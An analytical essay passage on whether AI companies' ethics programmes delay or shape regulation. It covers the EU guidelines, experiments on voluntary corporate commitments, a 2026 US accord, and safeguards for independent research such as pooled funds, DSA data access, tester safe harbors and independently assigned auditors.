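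Wagner's other main example is the European Commission, which planned to base its AI ethics guidelines on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asked why it did not simply call on companies to respect those rights, since people can sue a company for violating their legal rights but not for breaking a guideline. The Commission also hinted at stricter rules without saying what would trigger them. Wagner pointed out that it might not act until companies had violated the guidelines often and in public.

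Wagner thought ethical frameworks could be worth taking seriously and proposed six minimum criteria for them. Among other things, a framework should involve outsiders early, allow independent oversight and specify what happens when its commitments conflict with existing law. Most of the programmes in the preceding sections would fail at least one of these criteria.

Wagner's essay shows that people in politics were treating ethics and law as alternatives, but not that the law would have come sooner without the ethics. He describes policymakers who were "unable or unwilling" to regulate and found ethics an easy option. If they were already unwilling, the turn to ethics was partly a result of their reluctance, and without it there might have been no rules of any kind.

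Rodrigo Ochigame made the accusation in The Intercept's *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* (2019), after 14 months as a graduate researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame left the group when Ito admitted taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Ito financed projects through a $27 million fund for AI ethics at MIT and Harvard. The fund's first director had led Google's public policy work on AI. Most of the money came from the technology investors Pierre Omidyar, who founded eBay, and Reid Hoffman, a Microsoft board member, so it was more the personal wealth of people in the industry than corporate funding. Omidyar also funds The Intercept.

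Ochigame distinguishes between voluntary principles, mild laws that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban a technology. Companies tend to accept principles and mild laws and to oppose bans. Ochigame argues that talk of "ethical AI" helps companies by shifting the debate from whether to use a technology to how to adjust it. Microsoft, for example, lobbied in Washington state for a facial recognition law that required measures such as tests for bias. A system that recognised everyone equally well could pass such a test, but San Francisco's police still could not use it, because the city banned police use of facial recognition in 2019.

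San Francisco's ban is also some evidence against Ochigame's argument. Three other American cities passed similar bans that year, after Microsoft, Google and IBM had published principles, practices or tools for fairness. Those efforts may have affected the debate, but they did not stop local politicians from choosing the option the companies liked least.

Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns S.B. 10, a California measure that would have ended cash bail and expanded the use of algorithms to help decide whom to jail before trial. In November 2018, staff at the Partnership on AI asked academic members to contribute to a statement on it, writing that there was "room to impact this legislation". Ochigame and three colleagues opposed using the algorithms at all and objected that the draft treated bias as a technical fault that better data could fix. The final version added that many experts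 think nobody should be detained on a score alone without a hearing. Ito complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" what the lab said, but the lab remained a member.

This is good evidence that the Partnership tried to influence a law and preferred adjustment to a ban. It is weaker evidence that companies were protecting their products, because Ochigame says none of the major firms in the Partnership sold these algorithms. The statement was also about carrying out a binding law, not avoiding one. California's voters rejected S.B. 10 in a 2020 referendum.

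Some people in AI ethics rejected Ochigame's account of their field, but Green reports that several of the industry's best-known critics agreed with it. Safiya Noble called the article "all the way correct", and Ruha Benjamin said that many of them did not describe their work as "ethical AI". The two sides disagreed partly about whose work that label covers.

Ochigame also reports that Cynthia Dwork, who led early research on algorithmic fairness at Microsoft, said managers encouraged the work because the company wanted to offer an advertising service "free of regulatory problems". This complicates the claim, because here the prospect of regulation led to the research. Abdalla and Abdalla similarly argue that both tobacco and technology companies increased their funding of universities when they faced the threat of legislation. If so, ethics spending will tend to be highest just before a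 law is passed, and a simple comparison over time could make ethics programmes appear to cause regulation.

### Europe's missing red lines

At least two members of the EU's expert group, Thomas Metzinger and the consumer advocate Ursula Pachl, have blamed industry for removing the group's "red lines". By Metzinger's count, four of the group's 52 members were ethicists. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Pachl says that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl made sure the term disappeared from the guidelines. Bonefeld-Dahl, who headed Digitaleurope, a lobby group whose members include Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, did not want to comment. A section on the long-term risks of very intelligent systems also disappeared. Metzinger (2019) had warned in March, in *AI at the service of society*, slides for the European Parliament, that there were "no non-negotiable Red Lines any more", and the Commission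 presented the guidelines in April.

Outsiders had little chance to check the members' interests. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that the Commission refused to release their declarations of independence because the documents contained personal data. But funding did not determine every member's views. Access Now, one of the few campaign groups among the members, received money from technology companies and still pushed for regulation and red lines.

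Metzinger told university leaders at a conference in Paris that companies cultivate ethical debates to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, Times Higher Education reported. Companies did not avoid a European law altogether, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and the EU adopted it in 2024. According to Metzinger's article *Ethics washing made in Europe*, the red lines had included state scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons. The Act bans several uses of AI, including some kinds of social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their behaviour, but it does not cover military systems.

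Delay is harder to rule out. Two years passed between the guidelines and the proposal, and without the guidelines the Commission might have used that time to write a law. But the Act's preamble cites the guidelines and draws on their principles, so without them the Commission might instead have spent the two years arguing about where to begin. Even Metzinger thought the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

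The Commission also did not always follow the group's advice. When it published a white paper on AI in February 2020, two of the group's ethicists complained that it had not listened to its own experts, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. If they were right, industry's control of the group's text mattered less than both sides supposed.

### Experiments on voters, activists and officials

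Unlike case studies, experiments can show what would have happened without a voluntary programme, at least to people's opinions. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports the best-known of these experiments, which separately tested how American voters, environmental activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programmes. The conservation society Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists.

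Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. This makes sense, because a common argument for a law is that it covers companies that would otherwise do nothing. Malhotra (Stanford GSB, 2019) explains that a company may be trying to signal that it is solving the problem and that onerous rules are unnecessary.

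The results for activists and officials are more troubling than the result for voters. Activists decide which campaigns to run and officials may decide whether to start drafting a rule, while voters may forget a company's promise before the next election.

Dana and Nadler found nearly the opposite in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (2019). In their two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, announcing a corporate change could increase public support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's politics.

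The two findings may be compatible because they concern different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what the companies had already started doing. A company that sells cage-free eggs shows that doing so is feasible, so a law requiring it of every company looks reasonable. Malhotra and colleagues studied demand for rules that went much further than the companies had. If this explanation is right, a developer that publishes a safety framework could increase support for a law requiring frameworks, like California's, while reducing support for a law that lets the government stop a release. That would fit Ochigame's suspicion that voluntary ethics steers legislators towards mild rules.

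Kolcava's experiment, run in Switzerland in late 2019, provides the most detailed numbers. A representative sample of 2,112 people answered questions about either plastic packaging or car emissions. One group first read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. A second read about companies' voluntary measures, such as the retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by an amount equal to almost 5% of household plastic waste. A third read the same promises followed by a magazine-style article accusing the companies of greenwashing. The table shows how much each text changed average agreement on a seven-point scale, compared with the neutral text.

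| Statement | Promises: plastic | Promises: cars | Promises and accusation: plastic | Promises and accusation: cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies' measures substantially reduce the harm | -0.04 | -0.08 | -0.83 | -0.54 |
| The law should make companies report publicly on their progress | -0.22 | -0.03 | -0.19 | +0.24 |
| The law should drastically reduce use of the product | -0.13 | +0.14 | -0.04 | +0.18 |

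The promises had no statistically significant effect on support for either kind of law. They also did not convince readers that the measures worked. Readers rated the companies' efforts as stronger, so they had understood the text, but they apparently did not conclude that the companies had the problem under control. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what happens to support for regulation when people believe such measures work.

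The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 350 people in each group, it would have missed a true fall of a quarter of a point more often than not. The largest measured fall, 0.22 points, is compatible with anything from a fall of about half a point to a very slight rise. The averages may also combine opposite reactions. After reading the promises, people on the left seemed to want less regulation and people on the right slightly more, although differences between political groups are less reliable than the main results.

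The accusation of greenwashing greatly reduced belief in the companies' measures, but it barely changed what people wanted the government to do. Kolcava suggests that many people already had firm views, since 88% of the sample ranked one of the two issues among the country's top three environmental problems. Persuading the public that a company is ethics-washing may likewise do little to get a law passed.

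Nobody seems to have run the same experiment on AI companies, and the result is hard to guess. People have had less time to form firm views about AI than about plastic waste, so their opinions should be easier to change. But they may also distrust technology companies too much to believe their promises. In a good experiment, researchers would tell some people about one company's safety commitments, others about an industry-wide commitment, and others nothing. They would then ask all three groups about a law that makes those commitments compulsory and, separately, about a much stricter one. The participants should include legislators' staff, because they may read the commitments more closely than voters do.

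### Influence on officials

Companies can also affect policy without changing public opinion. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry instead of the public. The table lists the channels of influence the experts mentioned most often.

| Channel | What it involves | Interviews |
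|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and similar efforts to persuade officials | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers or the direction of research | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what officials learn about the technology | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' respect for prestigious people and companies | 7 |
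| Media capture | Influencing coverage | 7 |

Ethics programmes could work through most of these channels. Principles and voluntary commitments set an agenda, funded research supplies experts, and a famous safety team gives a company status. Ordinary lobbying, which came second, can weaken a bill without an ethics programme.

The numbers count how many experts raised each channel of influence and don't measure how much it changed any law. Interviews probably undercount the subtler channels, because an official who has adopted a company's way of thinking may not notice it. The experts mainly worried that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. By 2026, much of the argument was instead about whether the leading companies wanted rules that would hurt their competitors.

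### Avoiding the law or shaping it

On 29 September 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

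The accord asks for fairly modest measures and most of the leading American developers have joined. It resembles the programmes that worked best in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues, so there is reason to expect it to reduce demand for stricter rules. But according to Anthropic's explanation of why it dropped its pause commitment, American politics had already turned against regulation by February, so the accord did not create that reluctance. It may be an example of what Wagner described, where a government that does not want to regulate chooses something easier. Better evidence of pre-emption would be legislators citing the accord as their reason for opposing a bill they had previously supported.

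One of the companies in the accord still asked for a law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. Under his plan, the government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026).

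Sacks's charge is almost the reverse of Wagner's, because it suggests that a company is using safety to obtain a law that suits it. Ochigame noted in 2019 that the two could fit together. Large firms may prefer mild regulation to none, because they can afford compliance specialists. Suppose a set of compulsory tests costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but 20% for a start-up that takes in $100 million. If the large company lobbied for the tests and against a ban, both charges would be partly right.

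A company's response to a particular bill reveals more about its motives than its public statements do, because a company that wants to avoid law and one that wants to shape it can both praise "sensible regulation". A company trying to avoid law will oppose binding versions of its own commitments and point to the voluntary ones. A company trying to exclude rivals will support the bill but ask for expensive procedures that also apply to small developers. A company that sincerely wants the public protected should support limits that cost it money and accept exemptions for companies whose models pose little danger. Researchers could check this by comparing successive drafts of a bill with the amendments each company requested, including private requests.

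On that test, Amodei's plan is hard to classify until it becomes a bill. A power to block training would fall mainly on the most advanced developers, including Anthropic, so requesting it would make little sense if the aim were to burden start-ups. The waiting period could help or hurt Anthropic, depending on which models it covered. If it applied only to the most capable models, a competitor just below the threshold could use the 60 to 90 days to catch up. If the threshold were lower, the competitor would have to wait too, and Anthropic would keep its lead.

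*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. The actual amendments would show whether the company objected to badly drafted clauses, which would be consistent with Amodei's plan, or to the same duties he now proposes, which would contradict it.

A rule that hurts smaller competitors may still be a good rule. Requiring drug makers to count deaths before selling heart drugs would have been hardest on small firms, but it would have saved many lives. To establish regulatory capture, a critic would need to show that a fairer rule could have protected the public equally well and that the company worked against it.

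## Safeguards for independent research and oversight

Suppose university researchers suspect that a popular chatbot encourages eating disorders in teenagers who talk to it for weeks, and the developer denies it. They want to run thousands of simulated conversations and compare them with what the chatbot tells real teenagers, but the developer currently controls most of what they need.

| What the team needs | Who controls it now | Safeguards that would help |
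|---|---|---|
| Money | Companies, a few large foundations and public funders | Pooled funds |
| Access | The developer, which can close the team's accounts and holds the real conversations | Data access law, independent auditors |
| Freedom to publish | The developer, if its money or data came with conditions | Limits on industry ties, data access law |
| Safety from lawsuits | The developer, which writes the terms of service | Legal protection for testers |

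A developer can stop a study by controlling just one thing it depends on, such as its funding or the team's access to the developer's systems. If the developer closes the team's accounts, even a generous independent grant won't help much.

### Disclosure

Disclosure is meant to stop conflicts of interest from misleading readers. Authors say who has paid them, and readers can trust the work a little less if they think the money influenced it. Technology companies use this reasoning themselves. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google once dismissed a campaign group's criticism because the group was funded by Oracle, a Google rival.

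Disclosing ties to companies takes little effort, but authors often don't do it, as the journal papers on social media showed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors thanked a company for funding and also declared that they had no competing interests. They probably didn't think the funding counted as a competing interest, since anyone trying to hide it would be unlikely to acknowledge it in print. Journals could ask more specific questions and share a database of researchers' ties. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would also make retraction mandatory when authors fail to disclose, which seems harsh when an author has only forgotten a grant.

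Even perfect disclosure does little about industrial selection, because it tells readers nothing about the studies nobody funded.

Disclosure by companies might achieve more. Medical researchers register many trials before they know the results, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that technology companies should at least have to reveal which experiments they run on people. The chatbot's developer would then have to say whether it had ever studied eating disorders. A stricter rule could require companies to publish the results after a few years, but like the verdicts against Meta, it might discourage them from doing the research.

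### Sequestration

Some critics think disclosure identifies the problem without solving it. They prefer sequestration, which the ethicist Daniel Goldberg, quoted by Abdalla and Abdalla, describes as "eliminating or at least severely curtailing relationships" between an industry and a profession. This would prevent companies from swaying researchers with money and from choosing which researchers prosper.

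The usual model for such safeguards is Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, which requires governments to protect their public health policies from the tobacco industry's interests. It binds governments but does not cover who may pay for research, so a ban on company funding for AI ethics would go further. Some medical journals do go further on tobacco and refuse papers the industry has funded.

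Abdalla and Abdalla propose a milder rule for AI. Researchers who study how technology affects society would have to be financially independent of technology companies, while those working on technical problems could still take company money. The two groups would be hard to separate, since developing a method to reduce bias in hiring software, for example, involves both kinds of work.

A strict rule would also exclude many qualified people. One of the paper's two authors had been an intern at Google and received funding from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. A time limit would help, and the three to five years that leading journals use for disclosure would be a reasonable start.

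### Pooled funds

A pooled fund accepts company money but doesn't let the company decide who receives it. This also makes it harder for the company to punish critics. Imperial Tobacco supported an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty, but withdrew the money after law students helped bring charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. A company that pays into a general fund, as FAccT's sponsors do, can stop contributing but cannot single out one recipient.

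The Health Effects Institute, founded in 1980 to study air pollution, is an older model. The American government and the motor industry each provide about half of its core funding. One committee selects the research, a separate committee reviews it, and the institute publishes the results whether or not its sponsors like them. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed them. This is good evidence that a body partly funded by an industry can reach a conclusion the industry dislikes, at least when the government provides the other half of the funding.

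Some AI safety funds look similar. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists created the AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. An outside organisation ran it at first, but the plan included an advisory committee with experts from AI companies, so its separation from industry was weaker than at the Health Effects Institute. The British government's Alignment Project, announced in 2025, combines public money with support from companies including Anthropic.

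A pooled fund that judges applicants by how much they publish can still favour researchers whom companies have already helped, as the simulations of public grants showed. Donors can also stop giving, which a compulsory levy would prevent. The levy could be small. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta spent $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024, while the American government spent $267 million on misinformation research during the four years of the Biden administration. About 0.15% of what Meta spent that year would match the government's average annual spending.

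### Legal rights to data

Even with plenty of money, the chatbot team could lack the evidence it needs, because the real conversations are on the developer's servers. When a company provides access voluntarily, it can limit what researchers study. In a project with the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit, Meta is giving four selected laboratories data about teenage users but does not let them request the specific content those teenagers saw. The laboratories therefore cannot check an earlier finding by Meta's own researchers that material related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body-image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers.

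The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data. The right applies to online platforms and search engines that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month, and a company that violates it can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Under Article 40, researchers studying "systemic risks", such as harm to minors or elections, can ask a company directly for data that is already public. Since October 2025, they have also been able to apply for non-public data through national regulators.

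The right to public data has had some effect, mainly because the European Commission enforced it. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes the evidence against X, which granted no applications for data access in the first five months and accepted 4.7% of them in May 2024. X told the Commission that three part-time employees assessed the applications. The Commission also decided that X may not use its terms of service to stop qualified researchers from collecting public posts with automated tools.

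Companies still differ widely in how many researchers' applications for data they approve. A post on media researcher Axel Bruns's blog, snurb.info, reports that X has rejected about three quarters of applications, while TikTok has approved about three quarters. Approval does not guarantee good data. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the data researchers receive differ from what ordinary users see, and that platforms keep much discretion over what to include.

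Non-public data has been much harder to get. Catalina Goanta and Adriana Iamnitchi were part of a team of three that applied on the first possible day for TikTok data about paid political content in Romania's 2024 election. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected the application on five of seven criteria. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) acknowledge their mistakes in *If at first you don’t succeed*. For example, they failed to prove that they were university researchers because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages. They had treated the application like a grant proposal, and now think a university needs to involve its lawyers, security officers and data protection staff from the start.

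Regulators had received only 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still approved none by September, according to a conference talk summarised in Bruns's *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). This is partly because new procedures are slow, and some caution is justified when the data could reveal people's private lives. But the cost of applying will favour large universities. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) describes how researchers need data to win grants but need grants to pay for the work of obtaining data.

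The law has recently begun to cover chatbots. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. If our team's chatbot is ChatGPT, the team could apply for records of real conversations, but nobody knows yet whether a regulator would release something so private. One compromise would be a secure facility where researchers can analyse the records but not copy them, as the United States does with census data. If the chatbot belongs to a developer the Commission hasn't designated, the team has no right to apply for the records.

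### Protection for testers and whistleblowers

Companies can still threaten or sue researchers who work without their help. Facebook threatened the NYU Ad Observatory, a university project that collected data about political advertising from volunteers. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, after it published research showing an increase in hate speech on the site. Such lawsuits can deter other researchers even if the company loses, because a small research group may be unable to afford the defence.

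People who test a chatbot may have to pretend to be 14-year-olds, which could break its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposes that developers protect people who test their models in good faith and in the public interest by promising not to take legal action against them and not to close their accounts. Testers would have to follow the established rules for reporting security flaws.

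The promises would be worth little if the developer alone decided who was acting in good faith, and at the time Meta and Anthropic reserved that right in their policies. Developers have a reason to be careful, because someone who tests whether a model will explain how to make a weapon looks much like someone who wants to make one. But this is a reason to let a neutral body decide who qualifies, since a developer that denies a harm is badly placed to judge the motives of people looking for it.

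Whistleblowers can reveal what outside testers would not find, such as a developer's own study of teenagers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks and report a catastrophic danger. The law defines this roughly as a danger that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An employee who reported that a chatbot encouraged eating disorders would probably have to rely on general employment law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct. The same would be true for most of the harms that Meta's former researchers described to Congress.

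### Auditors the company cannot choose

An auditor can see internal records that the company would not give to a university. But the company usually hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year. Under the Digital Services Act, large platforms pay for an annual independent audit and choose the auditor.

These auditors do sometimes give bad marks. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). But Pornhub again refused to check the age of every visitor, so an honest audit still needs a regulator to act on it.

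*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends rules for auditors of the leading AI developers. They include a public register of conflicts of interest, limits on selling the client other services, and a waiting period before staff can move between an auditor and a company it audits. These rules would help, but an auditor could follow all of them and still worry about losing the contract.

The best evidence for taking the choice of auditor away from companies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to one group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. In the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution as just under the legal limit when it was higher. Auditors in the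 new system reported much more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, these improvements can't be attributed to random assignment alone.

Repeating someone else's measurements would be harder in AI, because two competent auditors may disagree about how to test a chatbot for encouraging eating disorders. Few people are available to assign as auditors, and *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts own shares in the companies they would be auditing. A regulator could begin with a short list of approved auditors and rotate them, which would at least prevent a company from replacing one for reporting unfavorable findings.

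### Would separation cut researchers off?

The main objection to strict separation is that researchers would lose access to the systems they study. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that critical work is nearly impossible without access that only the companies can grant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject an "absolute firewall" both for this reason and because collaborating with companies is a good way to get academic ideas into products.

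Abdalla and Abdalla reply that the law could force companies to open their systems to academics who have no ties to them. Researchers would then depend much less on companies' goodwill, because access would be a right rather than a favour. This is a good answer in principle, but so far such a right barely works for non-public data. If universities banned all ties now, many researchers would lose the access they have and get nothing in return.

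It would therefore make sense to get the access laws working first and tighten the limits on ties as access improves. Limits on money can come sooner than limits on cooperation, because a researcher can use a company's data without being paid by the company. Researchers would still lose the informal help of employees who can tell them what records exist and what they mean. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data for this purpose, but according to the talk that Bruns summarised, the catalogues have been superficial so far. Until they improve, outside researchers may not know what to ask for.
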